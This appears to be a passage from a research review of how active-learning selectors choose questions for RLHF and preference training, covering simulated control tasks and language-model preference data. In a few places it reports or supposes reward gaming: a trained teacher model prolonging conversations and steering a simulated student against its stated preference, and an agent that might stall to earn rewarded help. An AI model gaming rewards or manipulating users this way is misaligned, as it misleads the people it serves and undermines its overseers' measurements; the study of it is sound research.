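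The main task was to find the phrases in a sentence that answer questions about a verb, such as who announced something and where. After 500 examples, the oracle had an F1 of 59.9, compared with 58.5 for random selection and 56.9 for uncertainty sampling, which came last. Picking the longest sentences scored 60.0. On a second task, writing the questions, the oracle ended at 31.1 and random selection at 31.3.

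To find the cause, Koshorek and colleagues repeated the comparison of the five candidates with a different random seed, which changes only the chance events in training. They then checked where the first winner ranked the second time, and averaged 1 divided by its rank. This score is 1 if the same candidate always wins, and pure chance gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 ≈ 0.46. For a simple linear name tagger the score was 1, and with that tagger the oracle beat random selection by at least 9.5%. For neural networks, on both name tagging and the main task, the score was much lower and closer to chance, because the winning candidate had often just had a lucky training run.

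Fang and colleagues' main experiments used the same kind of linear tagger, so their rewards were probably much less noisy than they would have been with a neural network. Their version with a pre-trained tagger used a neural network and still outperformed the methods it was compared with, which is some evidence that a good starting model helps. Reward models for chatbots are large neural networks, so a developer who wants to train a selector for one should run the test with two seeds first.

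Koshorek and colleagues conclude that a trained selector is even less likely than the oracle to achieve meaningful gains. That is too strong, because the longest-sentence rule beat the oracle at five of nine checkpoints, so the oracle is not a true upper limit. The oracle bases each choice on a single noisy trial, whereas a trained selector can average over thousands of trials and might learn a rule such as "pick long sentences". That rule would be less useful than it looked, however, because long sentences take longer to label, and a budget counted in sentences doesn't include the extra time.

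### Work since 2025

Recent projects have kept the basic formulation and changed what the selector controls. *RELEAP* (2025) selects health records for labelling. Its selector sets the weights on three fixed criteria (uncertainty, diversity and disagreement within a committee of models) instead of scoring records itself. This limits how strange its choices can become, since every choice still has to score well on a familiar criterion. The selector's reward combines the immediate gain with the gains over the next few rounds, so one improvement can count towards several decisions, and the rewards no longer add up to final minus initial performance.

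*Labeled TrustSet Guided* (2026) trains its selector by splitting the already labelled data into a pretend labelled set and a pretend unlabelled pool. The selector learns to pick clusters from the pretend pool and then applies the same policy to the real one. The pretend pool may not resemble the real one, because earlier rounds of selection produced the labelled data. *Adaptive Active Learning for Regression via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach from predicting categories to predicting numbers. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gathers feedback from crowds to train an agent, still uses an untrained rule and asks about the actions with the highest uncertainty after each episode.

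### Language models trained to ask questions

A chatbot that asks its user questions is also a selector, and it can write any question. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach a simulated student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a frozen second model estimated the probability of each preference, and the teacher received a reward based on that estimate. A good question about how the student likes to learn therefore brought a reward as soon as the student answered.

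One version of the teacher was rewarded for each increase in the probability of the student's true preference. A judge model compared its conversations with those of a baseline trained without this extra reward, and preferred them on personalisation in 75% of comparisons but on overall quality in only 40%. A version whose reward used the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality. The quality test gave the baseline an advantage, because the baseline's training reward came from preferences labelled with the same prompt that the judge used.

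Other versions went wrong in ways predictable from the arithmetic. One rewarded the teacher after every turn with the current level of the estimate, p − ½, where p is the probability of the true preference. If p reaches 0.9 on the first turn and stays there, each turn earns 0.4, so ten turns earn 4 even though the last nine add no information. Rewarding increases in the estimate would give a total of 0.4 however long the conversation lasted. The teacher gamed the per-turn reward in training. Conversations grew longer, and the judge preferred the logarithm-based version in 81% of quality comparisons between the two.

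Another version rewarded low entropy in the estimate, whichever preference the estimate favored. Suppose the student likes stories, but the teacher runs such a hands-on lesson that the second model becomes 95% sure the student is a hands-on learner. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, which earns a reward of 0.71, while the probability of the true preference falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The trained teacher was the best of all the versions with hands-on students and the worst with students who liked stories. In one conversation, it continued with activities after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior".

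This behavior resembles the leading question from the theory of steering, but the evidence is weaker than for the longer conversations. The explanation is based on the two sets of win rates and some sample conversations. The baseline behaved similarly without any entropy reward, because its main reward did not depend on the student's preferences. The low-entropy reward may have strengthened an existing tendency.

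Rewarding changes in the estimate removes the teacher's incentive to prolong the conversation, but not its incentive to mislead the second model. The changes add up to the final estimate minus the first, so the teacher still gets more reward if the second model ends up confident. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged. For conversations that end, the theorem also requires cancelling the final term, which their formula as written does not do. The accuracy version guards against misleading the second model by rewarding only confidence in the true preference, which is known in a simulator but not when a chatbot talks to real people.

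The students and the judge were language models, and the trained teachers faced only two types of student. A second task, recommending exercise to users with 20 personal attributes, tested only a scripted adviser.

### Untested risks with human answers

None of these studies shows a trained selector gaming feedback from real people. Most could not have, because they replay stored labels, so an item gets the same answer however the selector behaves. These replay experiments did reveal noise, poor transfer and wasted labels. The remaining risks follow from how the rewards are built.

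The held-out set may be too small to measure the value of one answer. Fang and colleagues' best selector for German gained an average of 0.3 points of F1 per label. On a held-out set of 200 comparisons, accuracy can only change in steps of 0.5 points, so many useful answers would get no reward and some useless ones would get 0.5 points. A developer with 10,000 answers could hold out 2,000, a fifth of them, to get steps of 0.05 points. Haußmann and colleagues' early experiments suggest that those answers might be more useful as training data. Desreumaux and Lemaire also warn that a small test set may give a poor estimate of performance, though they did not study the effect.

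A worse mistake is to take the held-out questions from those the selector has chosen. Suppose half the questions in the pool are easy, and the reward model gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on the pool is 77.5%. If the selector fills 90% of its batches with easy questions, measured accuracy rises to 91.5% although the reward model is no better. Drawing the held-out questions at random from the pool prevents this error, and importance weighting can correct it if the developer knows how likely each question was to be chosen.

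Haußmann and colleagues' method would also reward the selector for annotators' mistakes. Suppose the reward model gives the better of two replies a 95% chance of winning, and an annotator accidentally picks the other. If training on that answer raises the probability of the wrong reply from 5% to 60%, the selector's reward is 0.55. A correct answer that raised the probability of the better reply from 95% to 97% would give a reward of only 0.02. The experiments used image labels, which are nearly always right, so they would not have revealed this problem. With human preferences, a selector might learn to choose questions that people are likely to get wrong.

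A judge model could bias selection in the opposite direction. If it supplies the held-out answers and favours long replies, each human answer favouring a short reply moves the reward model away from the judge and lowers the reward model's measured accuracy. The selector would then get more reward by skipping the questions on which people and the judge disagree, where human answers are most needed.

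The same problem would affect a router, which decides who answers each question. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes one that passes cases from a reward model to a stronger language model, which costs more to run, when the reward model is uncertain. The router in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* learns how reliable each of several reward models is and chooses among them. Neither router sends any questions to people. If a developer trained a router to choose between people and an AI judge, and scored it against that judge's own answers, the router would learn to stop asking people, because a human answer could never score higher than the judge's.

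Simulated runs also leave out much of what happens in deployment. An annotator might tire and give worse answers when a selector sends 500 difficult pairs in a row, and in RLHF the pool of pairs changes as the policy does. Neither happens when a selector is trained on a frozen archive of stored answers.

The effect of a short horizon is harder to assess. Suppose the first question on a new topic lowers accuracy by 1 point, and the next ten together raise it by 8. A selector that looks only one step ahead, like the one in *Labeled TrustSet Guided*, would never ask the first question. Koshorek and colleagues tested whether greedy choices were limiting their oracle by making 30% of its choices random, and it did about as well as before. But random choices don't test the value of planning, and they thought a proper search over sequences of questions would take too much computation. A longer horizon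 also makes it harder to tell which question caused a later gain, and with neural networks, estimates of a single step's effect were already close to chance.

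## Experiments in simulated control tasks

Simulated control tasks let researchers measure how a selector affects the trained policy's behavior. Developers who use RLHF care more about this than about classifier accuracy, which they can test by replaying stored labels. The agent learns to control a walking robot or play a video game. The simulator contains a true reward function, such as forward speed or the game score, that the agent never sees. A program uses this function to answer each comparison, picking the clip with the higher total reward. Researchers score the trained agent with the same function, so they can give two selectors the same number of labels and compare the resulting agents' scores.

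### Disagreement against random choice in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games. To find out what selecting questions by ensemble disagreement contributed, they ran an ablation in which they selected questions at random and left the rest of the system unchanged. A program supplied the answers, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game.

Selecting questions by disagreement gave mixed results. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it made performance worse in some tasks. Clarke's Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), summarises the same results as better than random choice on some tasks, no different on others, and worse on the rest. The original learning curves average five runs for the robots and three for the games, too few to settle small differences. A 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues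 dropped the disagreement selector.

Another of the 2017 ablations supports asking questions throughout training. When the agent got all its answers at the start, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### When selection beats chance

Clarke tested seven explanations for the mixed results. Most of the experiments used CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and counted how many answers the agent needed to solve the task. A program gave the answers.

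Batch size was part of the problem. With information gain as the criterion, the agent needed more answers when the selector picked ten pairs at once than when it picked one pair, updated the reward model and picked again. Pairs picked together were redundant, which diversity criteria are meant to prevent. Christiano and colleagues' first batch was much larger, at 500 pairs. Retraining the reward model from scratch after every batch also helped, but it helped random selection too.

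With both changes in place, Clarke compared random choice with four acquisition functions, including information gain and the ensemble spread that the 2017 selector used. None of the four did significantly better than random choice, so using a more principled formula than the 2017 score did not help, at least on CartPole.

The scores did contain some information. Clarke added 50 copies of one pair to a pool of 50 pairs. About half of the pairs chosen at random were then duplicates, so random selection needed more answers to solve the task, while selection by information gain did about as well as before. Because the test was designed to handicap random selection, it shows only that the selector can avoid obviously redundant questions.

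The task may have been too easy for the selector to help. An agent can solve CartPole with about 30 answers, but the neural network uncertainty estimates that the selector relies on tend to be poor until the networks have been trained on more examples than that.

To test this, Clarke used a four-by-four grid in which the agent must reach a goal square. When the agent moved at random, 17% of its clips reached the goal, so about 28% of random pairs set a successful clip against an unsuccessful one. Random choice performed well, though Clarke ran this version only once. A harder version had a lava square near the goal and clips only one step long. About 95% of these clips had zero reward, 4% ended in the lava and 1% reached the goal. Roughly nine in ten random pairs therefore compared two clips with zero reward, and only one in fifty included a success. On this grid, selecting pairs by information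 gain or by ensemble spread took fewer answers than random choice, averaged over three runs.

Clarke concluded that active selection helps when a task needs many answers and informative behaviour is uncommon but still appears in the candidate pool. By Clarke's account, the 2017 selector scored ten random pairs for every one it kept. If one pair in fifty includes a success, ten candidates have an 18% chance of containing such a pair. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is only 1%, so there is usually no such pair to select, whatever the acquisition function.

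### Query-policy misalignment

A selector can also fail by asking about behaviour that no longer matters. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in PEBBLE, a popular training method that saves simulation time by storing and reusing the agent's past experience. The selector draws its questions from the same store, which includes behaviour from when the agent was much less competent.

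In Hu and colleagues' first demonstration, a point moved across a flat square towards a goal in the opposite corner. A program answered only eight comparisons, preferring clips closer to the goal. Hu and colleagues plotted the clips each selector chose and the places the current policy visited. Both random choice and disagreement often picked clips from places the policy no longer went. The answers may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little for the policy. Disagreement was therefore a poor criterion here, though nothing had exploited it. The agent learned faster when the questions covered only its recent behaviour.

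The fix takes very little code. PEBBLE's selector drew on the last 100 trajectories (complete records of an attempt at the task), and Hu and colleagues cut this to 10 for most tasks. Within that smaller pool, their method picks pairs at random, using a single reward model and no uncertainty score. They tested it on six locomotion tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with a program answering from the true reward. These are some of the average final results:

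| Task | Answers | PEBBLE with disagreement | Hu and colleagues' full method | Agent trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (success rate) | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The full method includes two other changes, so the table overstates what selection achieved. Half of the experience used to train the policy came from recent trajectories, and the method cut each pair of clips into many shorter pairs with the same answer. The results also varied a lot. On the quadruped task, both methods had a standard deviation of about 300, which is larger than the difference between their results.

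Hu and colleagues also tested the new selection rule on its own by adding it to PEBBLE on three of the locomotion tasks. The selected clips became much more typical of the current policy, and the scores rose considerably. Their own method performed worse when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store, hoping to find high-reward behaviour there.

They support the rule with a bound on how wrong the agent's estimate of its own prospects can be:

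average error in estimated value ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α

Here ε is the reward model's average error over the situations the current policy visits, γ is the discount factor, and α is the error in estimating long-run value from the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the bound. The bound does not include reward errors in situations the policy never visits.

But the bound is about judging the current policy, and a developer also wants to find a better one. If an early mistake in the reward model drives the agent away from a good way of walking, the agent produces no clips of that walk, so a selector restricted to recent behaviour cannot choose any for feedback. Hu and colleagues rely on the learning algorithm to keep trying new actions, and performance suffered when they removed the part of the algorithm that encourages this.

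Query-policy misalignment also can't explain the 2017 results, because Christiano and colleagues already drew their questions from the agent's latest behaviour. Hu and colleagues note that methods which train only on fresh experience don't have this problem. Hu and colleagues' results and Clarke's therefore give separate reasons why choosing questions by disagreement can fail to beat choosing them at random.

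### Asking what separates plausible policies

Recent behaviour is a rough guide to which questions matter. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tried to identify these questions directly by asking only about differences between policies that might be best.

In one example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. It has time for only four steps, so only two routes are worth considering. Both collect a cherry, one also collects an apple and the other some corn, and neither passes the pear. A selector designed to learn the whole reward function selects questions about all four foods, but the choice of route depends only on whether the person prefers the apple or the corn.

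The method repeats three steps.

1. It samples several reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far and trains a policy for each. These are the plausibly optimal policies.
2. It finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

When beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, the best question is the one whose answer would leave the smallest variance in the difference between the routes' values. Suppose the values of the apple and the corn each have a variance of 1, the value of the cherry has a variance of 100, and the difference between the routes is the apple's value minus the corn's. That difference has a variance of 2. An exact answer about the apple cuts it to 1, and an answer about the cherry leaves it at 2, yet a selector that maximises information about rewards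 asks about the cherry first. Choosing questions by the variance of the difference is therefore closer than plain information gain to measuring an answer's value for a decision.

The largest effects came from two tasks in which a simulated robot moves along a corridor and must stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated single clips by how fast the robot moved towards the goal. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, meaning how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on the true reward.

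| Selector | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions at random did slightly better than choosing them by information gain about the reward. In the swimmer task, Lindner and colleagues' method found much better policies, though it did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. A developer who judged selection methods by the reward model's accuracy might have missed this advantage.

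The corridors suit the method unusually well because the candidate clips came from a fixed policy that wandered along the whole corridor, so many of them showed places that didn't matter yet. In a simulated driving task, where a program compared whole trajectories, the method's lead over information gain was small.

Lindner and colleagues also built a version for neural networks and tested it on eight standard robotics tasks, with 1,400 comparisons answered by a program. Averaged over all eight, it learned good policies faster than random choice. It was clearly better than random choice on some tasks, such as the one-legged Hopper, but worse on a few, including HalfCheetah. They suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were in the pool, which fits Clarke's conclusion.

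In the corridor tasks, the full method took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for competing methods. The neural-network version trains three extra policies and takes about four times as long. This may be acceptable for a simulated robot, but training three extra copies of a large chatbot could cost more than collecting the human answers it saves.

The method also assumes a single environment. Lindner and colleagues warn that the resulting reward model may generalise poorly, because it contains little information about anything the candidate policies had in common. If the developer later uses that model in a kitchen where some routes miss the cherry, the cherry's value will start to matter. Ellis and colleagues' criterion is better suited to such cases because it lets the developer specify in advance which differences between reward functions will matter.

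### Selectors from 2025

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined the earlier ideas. The name stands for "diverse, uncertain, on-policy", where on-policy means typical of the current policy. The selector calculates how likely the current policy would be to take each recorded action, and favours trajectories with a high overall probability. Unlike a selector that keeps only recent trajectories, it can choose an old one if the agent would still behave the same way.

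From these trajectories, the selector forms pairs of clips and drops any pair on which all the reward models predict the same winner. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. If three models give a clip a 30%, 50% and 80% chance of winning, the score is 0.5. Finally, it groups pairs with similar predicted differences in reward and selects one from each group for human feedback. This filter depends on the reward model it is meant to improve. If the model's predictions don't account for a limp, the filter can treat a pair with a limping robot and a pair without one as duplicates.

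Feng and colleagues tested DUO on three locomotion tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with a program as the annotator. They compared it with five other methods but not, in the main experiments, with plain random choice. The nearest thing was Hu and colleagues' method, which picks at random from recent behaviour. DUO matched or beat the others on six of the seven tasks and came slightly behind Hu and colleagues' method on the running cheetah. On the door-opening task, all the methods ended at a similar level, but DUO needed about 2,760 answers while the others used almost their whole budget. (The text gives that budget as 5,000 and the figure as 4,000.)

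Some of DUO's advantage may be due to timing. Its diversity filter reduces the number of questions in each session, so DUO's budget lasts longer into training. On the walking quadruped, Feng and colleagues stretched the other methods' schedules to match DUO's. The other methods all improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

Another approach chooses when to ask, without ranking the questions. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) tests this on a simulated robot arm picking up a cube. Its selector, SPARQ, requests help when the agent's performance has dropped or has not improved for a set number of steps. A simulated expert then supplies the right action, and SPARQ must wait before asking again.

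| Selector | Success rate | Share of feedback budget used | Return after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| Always ask | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| Ask at random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| SPARQ | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

Muraleedharan and J H emphasise that SPARQ needed half as much help as constant asking, but random asking needed slightly less than SPARQ and achieved a slightly higher return. They attribute random asking's success to the simplicity of the task, where help is about equally useful at any time. They also report that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random asking, and they expect it to have a larger advantage on harder tasks, which they have not tested.

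The agent could also game SPARQ's reward. At each step, it receives the task reward plus a term for the expert's feedback, minus a fixed penalty if it asked. Suppose the feedback term is worth 0.20 and the penalty is 0.05. Each request then adds 0.15 to the agent's reward, and the agent can trigger requests by getting worse or failing to improve. The budget and the waiting period limit how much it could gain this way. Muraleedharan and J H do not report any such behaviour, and an agent that succeeds every time has little room for it, but on a harder task, stalling could increase the agent's reward.

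*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* selects questions for trainers of unknown reliability, who judge single actions as right or wrong. The underlying rule multiplies an action's relative probability by (C/(1 − C))^Δ, where C is the chance that a trainer is right and Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals. Two net approvals multiply the relative probability by 16 if the trainer's C is 0.8, leave it unchanged if C is 0.5, and divide it by 16 if C is 0.2. The agent can therefore learn even from a hostile trainer, by treating approval as evidence against an action. The method estimates each trainer's C as the answers come in.

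The tasks were three simple games (Taxi, Pacman and Frozen Lake) and blood glucose control in simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. A pre-trained agent stood in for the trainers. Asking about the most uncertain actions led to faster learning in most of the tasks, and the method outperformed its baselines on blood glucose control. The researchers call these results preliminary. The benefit was clearest in deterministic settings, where the same action always has the same result and uncertainty is easier to estimate.

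### Programs as annotators

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated annotators, which never tire or misread a clip. In the 2017 experiments, however, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on answers from people. On the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as program answers to equally useful. On most of the Atari games, agents trained on human answers did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer program answers. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule.

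People's answers also differed from the program's in ways that affected training. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car, and their agent outperformed one trained directly on the score. Human answers also worked better than the program's on the four-legged Ant, apparently because people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful. None of these runs compared choosing questions by disagreement with choosing them at random, so they don't show which method is better with human annotators.

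Feng and colleagues also tested DUO and PEBBLE with one person, who already knew the task. The goal was for a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The person answered 150 questions from each method. In ten tests after training, the DUO agent waved every time, and the PEBBLE agent hardly stood up. The difference is large, but it comes from one person and one behaviour. Both methods also select questions actively, so the test doesn't measure the benefit of active selection itself.

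Selectors that look for uncertainty probably do better with a perfect simulated annotator than with a person. If two clips have true rewards of 10.00 and 10.01, the simulated annotator always picks the second, and the reward model learns which clip is better. A person who followed the Bradley–Terry model would pick the second only 50.25% of the time, so the answer would be almost worthless. Feng and colleagues note that selectors that rank questions by entropy do about as well as those that use ensemble disagreement when the annotators are simulated, for which no pair is hard to judge.

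Feng and colleagues tested DUO with simulated teachers programmed to be irrational in five different ways, and it performed well with most of them. When the teacher gave wrong answers at a fixed rate, DUO did slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' method. This may be because Hu and colleagues' method has no uncertainty score for wrong answers to distort, but the two methods also differ in other ways. Human errors can cluster on certain questions, and a selector can choose those questions more often. A simulated teacher with a fixed error rate cannot reproduce this, because its mistakes are equally likely on every question.

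## Experiments with language-model preference data

Written replies have no true reward function to score them, as simulated robot tasks do, so experiments on text need another measure of success. Some researchers check how well the reward model predicts people's choices on comparisons held out of training. Others train a chatbot on the selected answers and test it on benchmarks, or use a judge model to assess whether its replies have improved. A selector can do well on one measure and badly on another.

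### Ensembles built from one language model

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble could pick out useful questions. They used an existing set of about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They estimated that 100,000 such comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work.

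Gleave and Irving hid all the answers and let the selector reveal 4,096 of them. At each step, the selector drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the answer to the one with the highest score. They tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance, and Thompson sampling, which picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward. Over five runs, none of the three did significantly better than random choice.

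To find out why, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated its predictions as the true probability of each answer. This let them separate irreducible noise from the ensemble's mistakes. They checked whether the ensemble's members disagreed most on the pairs where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for three members and at most 0.36 for 42, where 1 would mean that disagreement ranked the pairs in exactly the order of their error. Even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in its error.

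However, the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated. They could be used to estimate its overall error rate, but not to identify which errors more answers would fix, which a selector has to do.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and a different sample of the answers. Disagreement between members cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. They suggested building ensembles from separately pretrained models but did not test this.

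Any selector also had little room to outperform the others, because the same reward model trained on every available comparison matched people's choices only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Spreading the questions out

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, also used human answers about Reddit summaries, but their selector beat random choice. They attribute the earlier failure partly to poor uncertainty estimates and partly to redundant questions within batches. Batches are hard to avoid because retraining a large reward model after every answer takes too much computation.

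Their selector, BAL-PM, adds a second term to information gain:

score = information gain + β · e(x), where e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d

The new term, e(x), measures how much the prompt x would add to the variety of the prompts chosen so far. A language model turns each prompt into a list of d numbers, treated as a point in space, so that similar prompts lie close together. D(x) is twice the distance from x to one of its near neighbours, so it is large for unusual prompts. n(x) is the number of already chosen prompts within D(x)/2 of x, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant β sets the weight of variety relative to information.

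Suppose the pool contains 50 near-identical requests for tax advice, and the reward models disagree about all of them. Selecting by information gain alone would fill the batch with these requests, because their scores stay the same until the next retraining. BAL-PM updates n(x) after every pick, so choosing one of these requests lowers the scores of the others. The variety term also needs no answers, so errors in the reward models do not affect it.

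BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human answers than random selection on the Reddit summaries and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. Melo and colleagues measured these savings by the probability that the reward model assigned to people's choices, so the figures apply to the reward model and not to a chatbot trained with it.

The variety term may not fully explain BAL-PM's better results, because Gleave and Irving retrained the whole language model for each member of their ensemble, whereas Melo and colleagues froze it and trained several small networks on top. But BAL-PM also outperformed selectors that try to avoid redundancy by choosing questions at random in proportion to the questions' uncertainty scores, which suggests that deliberately covering different prompts helps.

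In *Reviving the Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton returned to classical experimental design, which favours varied batches without a separate term for diversity. They applied criteria based on Fisher information to the final layer of a reward model, the part that best fits the linear theory, and reported better results than other selectors across several language models. Their labels came from existing reward models rather than people, and they too aimed to improve a reward model, not a chatbot.

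### Asking where the policy is confident

Researchers who want to test the chatbot itself often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that skips the separate reward model. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons, making winning replies more likely and losing replies less likely. The chatbot's own probabilities then imply a reward for each reply:

r̂(x, A) = β log [p(A | x) / p₀(A | x)]

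Here p is the probability that the current chatbot gives to reply A, and p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began. A reply has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely. The constant β limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes et al., 2024) uses the implied reward to choose questions. It selects the pairs of replies with the largest difference |r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)|. A large difference means that the chatbot predicts with high confidence which reply will win, and the aim is to find pairs for which that prediction is wrong. A two-stage version first keeps the prompts for which the chatbot's own replies have the highest entropy, meaning they are hardest to predict, and then selects pairs by reward difference.

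Muldrew and colleagues justify the rule by noting that DPO weights the correction from each pair by σ(r̂(loser) − r̂(winner)). With a predicted gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the losing reply had the higher predicted score and 0.05 if the winning reply did. With no gap, the weight is 0.5 whichever reply wins.

Pairs with large gaps therefore get more weight on average only if the chatbot is wrong about more than half of them. Muldrew and colleagues expect the rule to help most early in training, when the chatbot is often wrong, and they found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. But if the chatbot was right about most of the selected pairs, they got less weight on average than evenly matched ones, and something else must explain any benefit.

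In one task, a version of GPT-2 completed film reviews so that they were positive. In the other, a Pythia model summarised Reddit posts. Both models have about 800 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. GPT-4, rather than people, labelled the pairs and judged the finished models. It compared the film reviews with reviews by the original model, and the summaries with summaries written by people. The table gives average win rates over nine runs.

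| Task | Answers | Random | Entropy only | Gap only | Entropy, then gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Muldrew and colleagues found that the gap rule improved results by 1 to 6 percentage points. Choosing prompts by entropy made little difference, so they recommend the gap rule alone. All the selectors performed about equally well after the first 128 answers. The formula explains this, because p equals p₀ before training begins, so every implied reward is zero and the selector has no basis for ranking.

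As the number of answers grew, the advantage over random choice shrank from 6 points to 2 on the film reviews and rose from 1 to 4 on the summaries. The experiment stopped at 768 answers, so it doesn't show what would happen with 10,000.

### Thirty models and nine ways to choose

Melikidze and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They used 30 models to write replies, drawn from 12 families and ranging from half a billion to 671 billion parameters. The main experiment used about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated rewards, and the spread of their predictions gave the uncertainty range.

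All the labels came from a judge model, Qwen3-235B. It rated each reply from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the reply with the higher average was labeled as preferred. On one benchmark, its choices matched human choices 63% of the time.

They tested nine selectors. Four of them ignore the ensemble:

- Random choice takes any two replies.
- UltraFeedback, named after the dataset it comes from, has the judge rate four random replies and pairs the best with one of the other three.
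- MaxMin has the judge rate all thirty and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs a reply from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. It assumes that the larger model's reply is better, so it needs no labels at all.

Three come from research on duelling bandits, a type of problem in which an algorithm learns which option is best by comparing two at a time:

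- InfoMax takes the pair whose win probability has the widest uncertainty range.
- DTS (double Thompson sampling) draws a plausible reward for every reply from its uncertainty range and takes the reply with the highest draw. It then draws again to find a different reply to pair with it.
- MaxMinLCB takes the reply with the best worst-case chance against all the others and pairs it with its most dangerous rival.

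The remaining two methods are new. DRTS works like DTS, except that it uses the second draw to find the worst reply. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one reply beats the other, which is the version of the gap criterion described at the start of this report.

Melikidze and colleagues used each selector's data to fine-tune a chatbot with 8 billion parameters by DPO and to train a reward model. They averaged the chatbot's scores on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and open-ended requests, and scored the reward model on RewardBench 2, a standard test for such models. Before training, the chatbot averaged 0.506 and the reward model scored 0.290, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the improvements, along with the average difference between the judge's ratings of the two replies in a pair.

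| Selector | Rating gap within a pair | Gain for the chatbot | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 for the chatbot or 0.02 for the reward model. By that standard, all three duelling-bandit methods produced a worse chatbot than random choice did.

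DTS and MaxMinLCB failed at this task because they aim for low regret, which is a sensible goal for a service that shows both replies to its users. They learn to put forward only the best replies, and even the losing replies in their pairs had average ratings of about 4.6 and 4.7 out of 5. DPO learns from the contrast between a winner and a loser, and these pairs contained very little. DPO also makes the losing reply less likely, even when that reply is excellent.

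InfoMax failed for a different reason: it tends to choose replies from small, old models, because their quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. The chatbot learned little from these pairs, since even the winning replies averaged only 3.7. For training the reward model, however, the data was about as good as randomly chosen data. All three criteria are poor choices for training a chatbot with DPO, but none of them was exploited.

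A wider gap does not always give the chatbot a larger gain. MaxMin had the widest average gap, 3.32, but its gain was 0.111, less than DeltaQwen's with a gap half as wide. Part of DeltaQwen's lead comes from the benchmark of open-ended requests, where scores moved far more than on the other three. Without that benchmark, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen and 0.036 for random choice.

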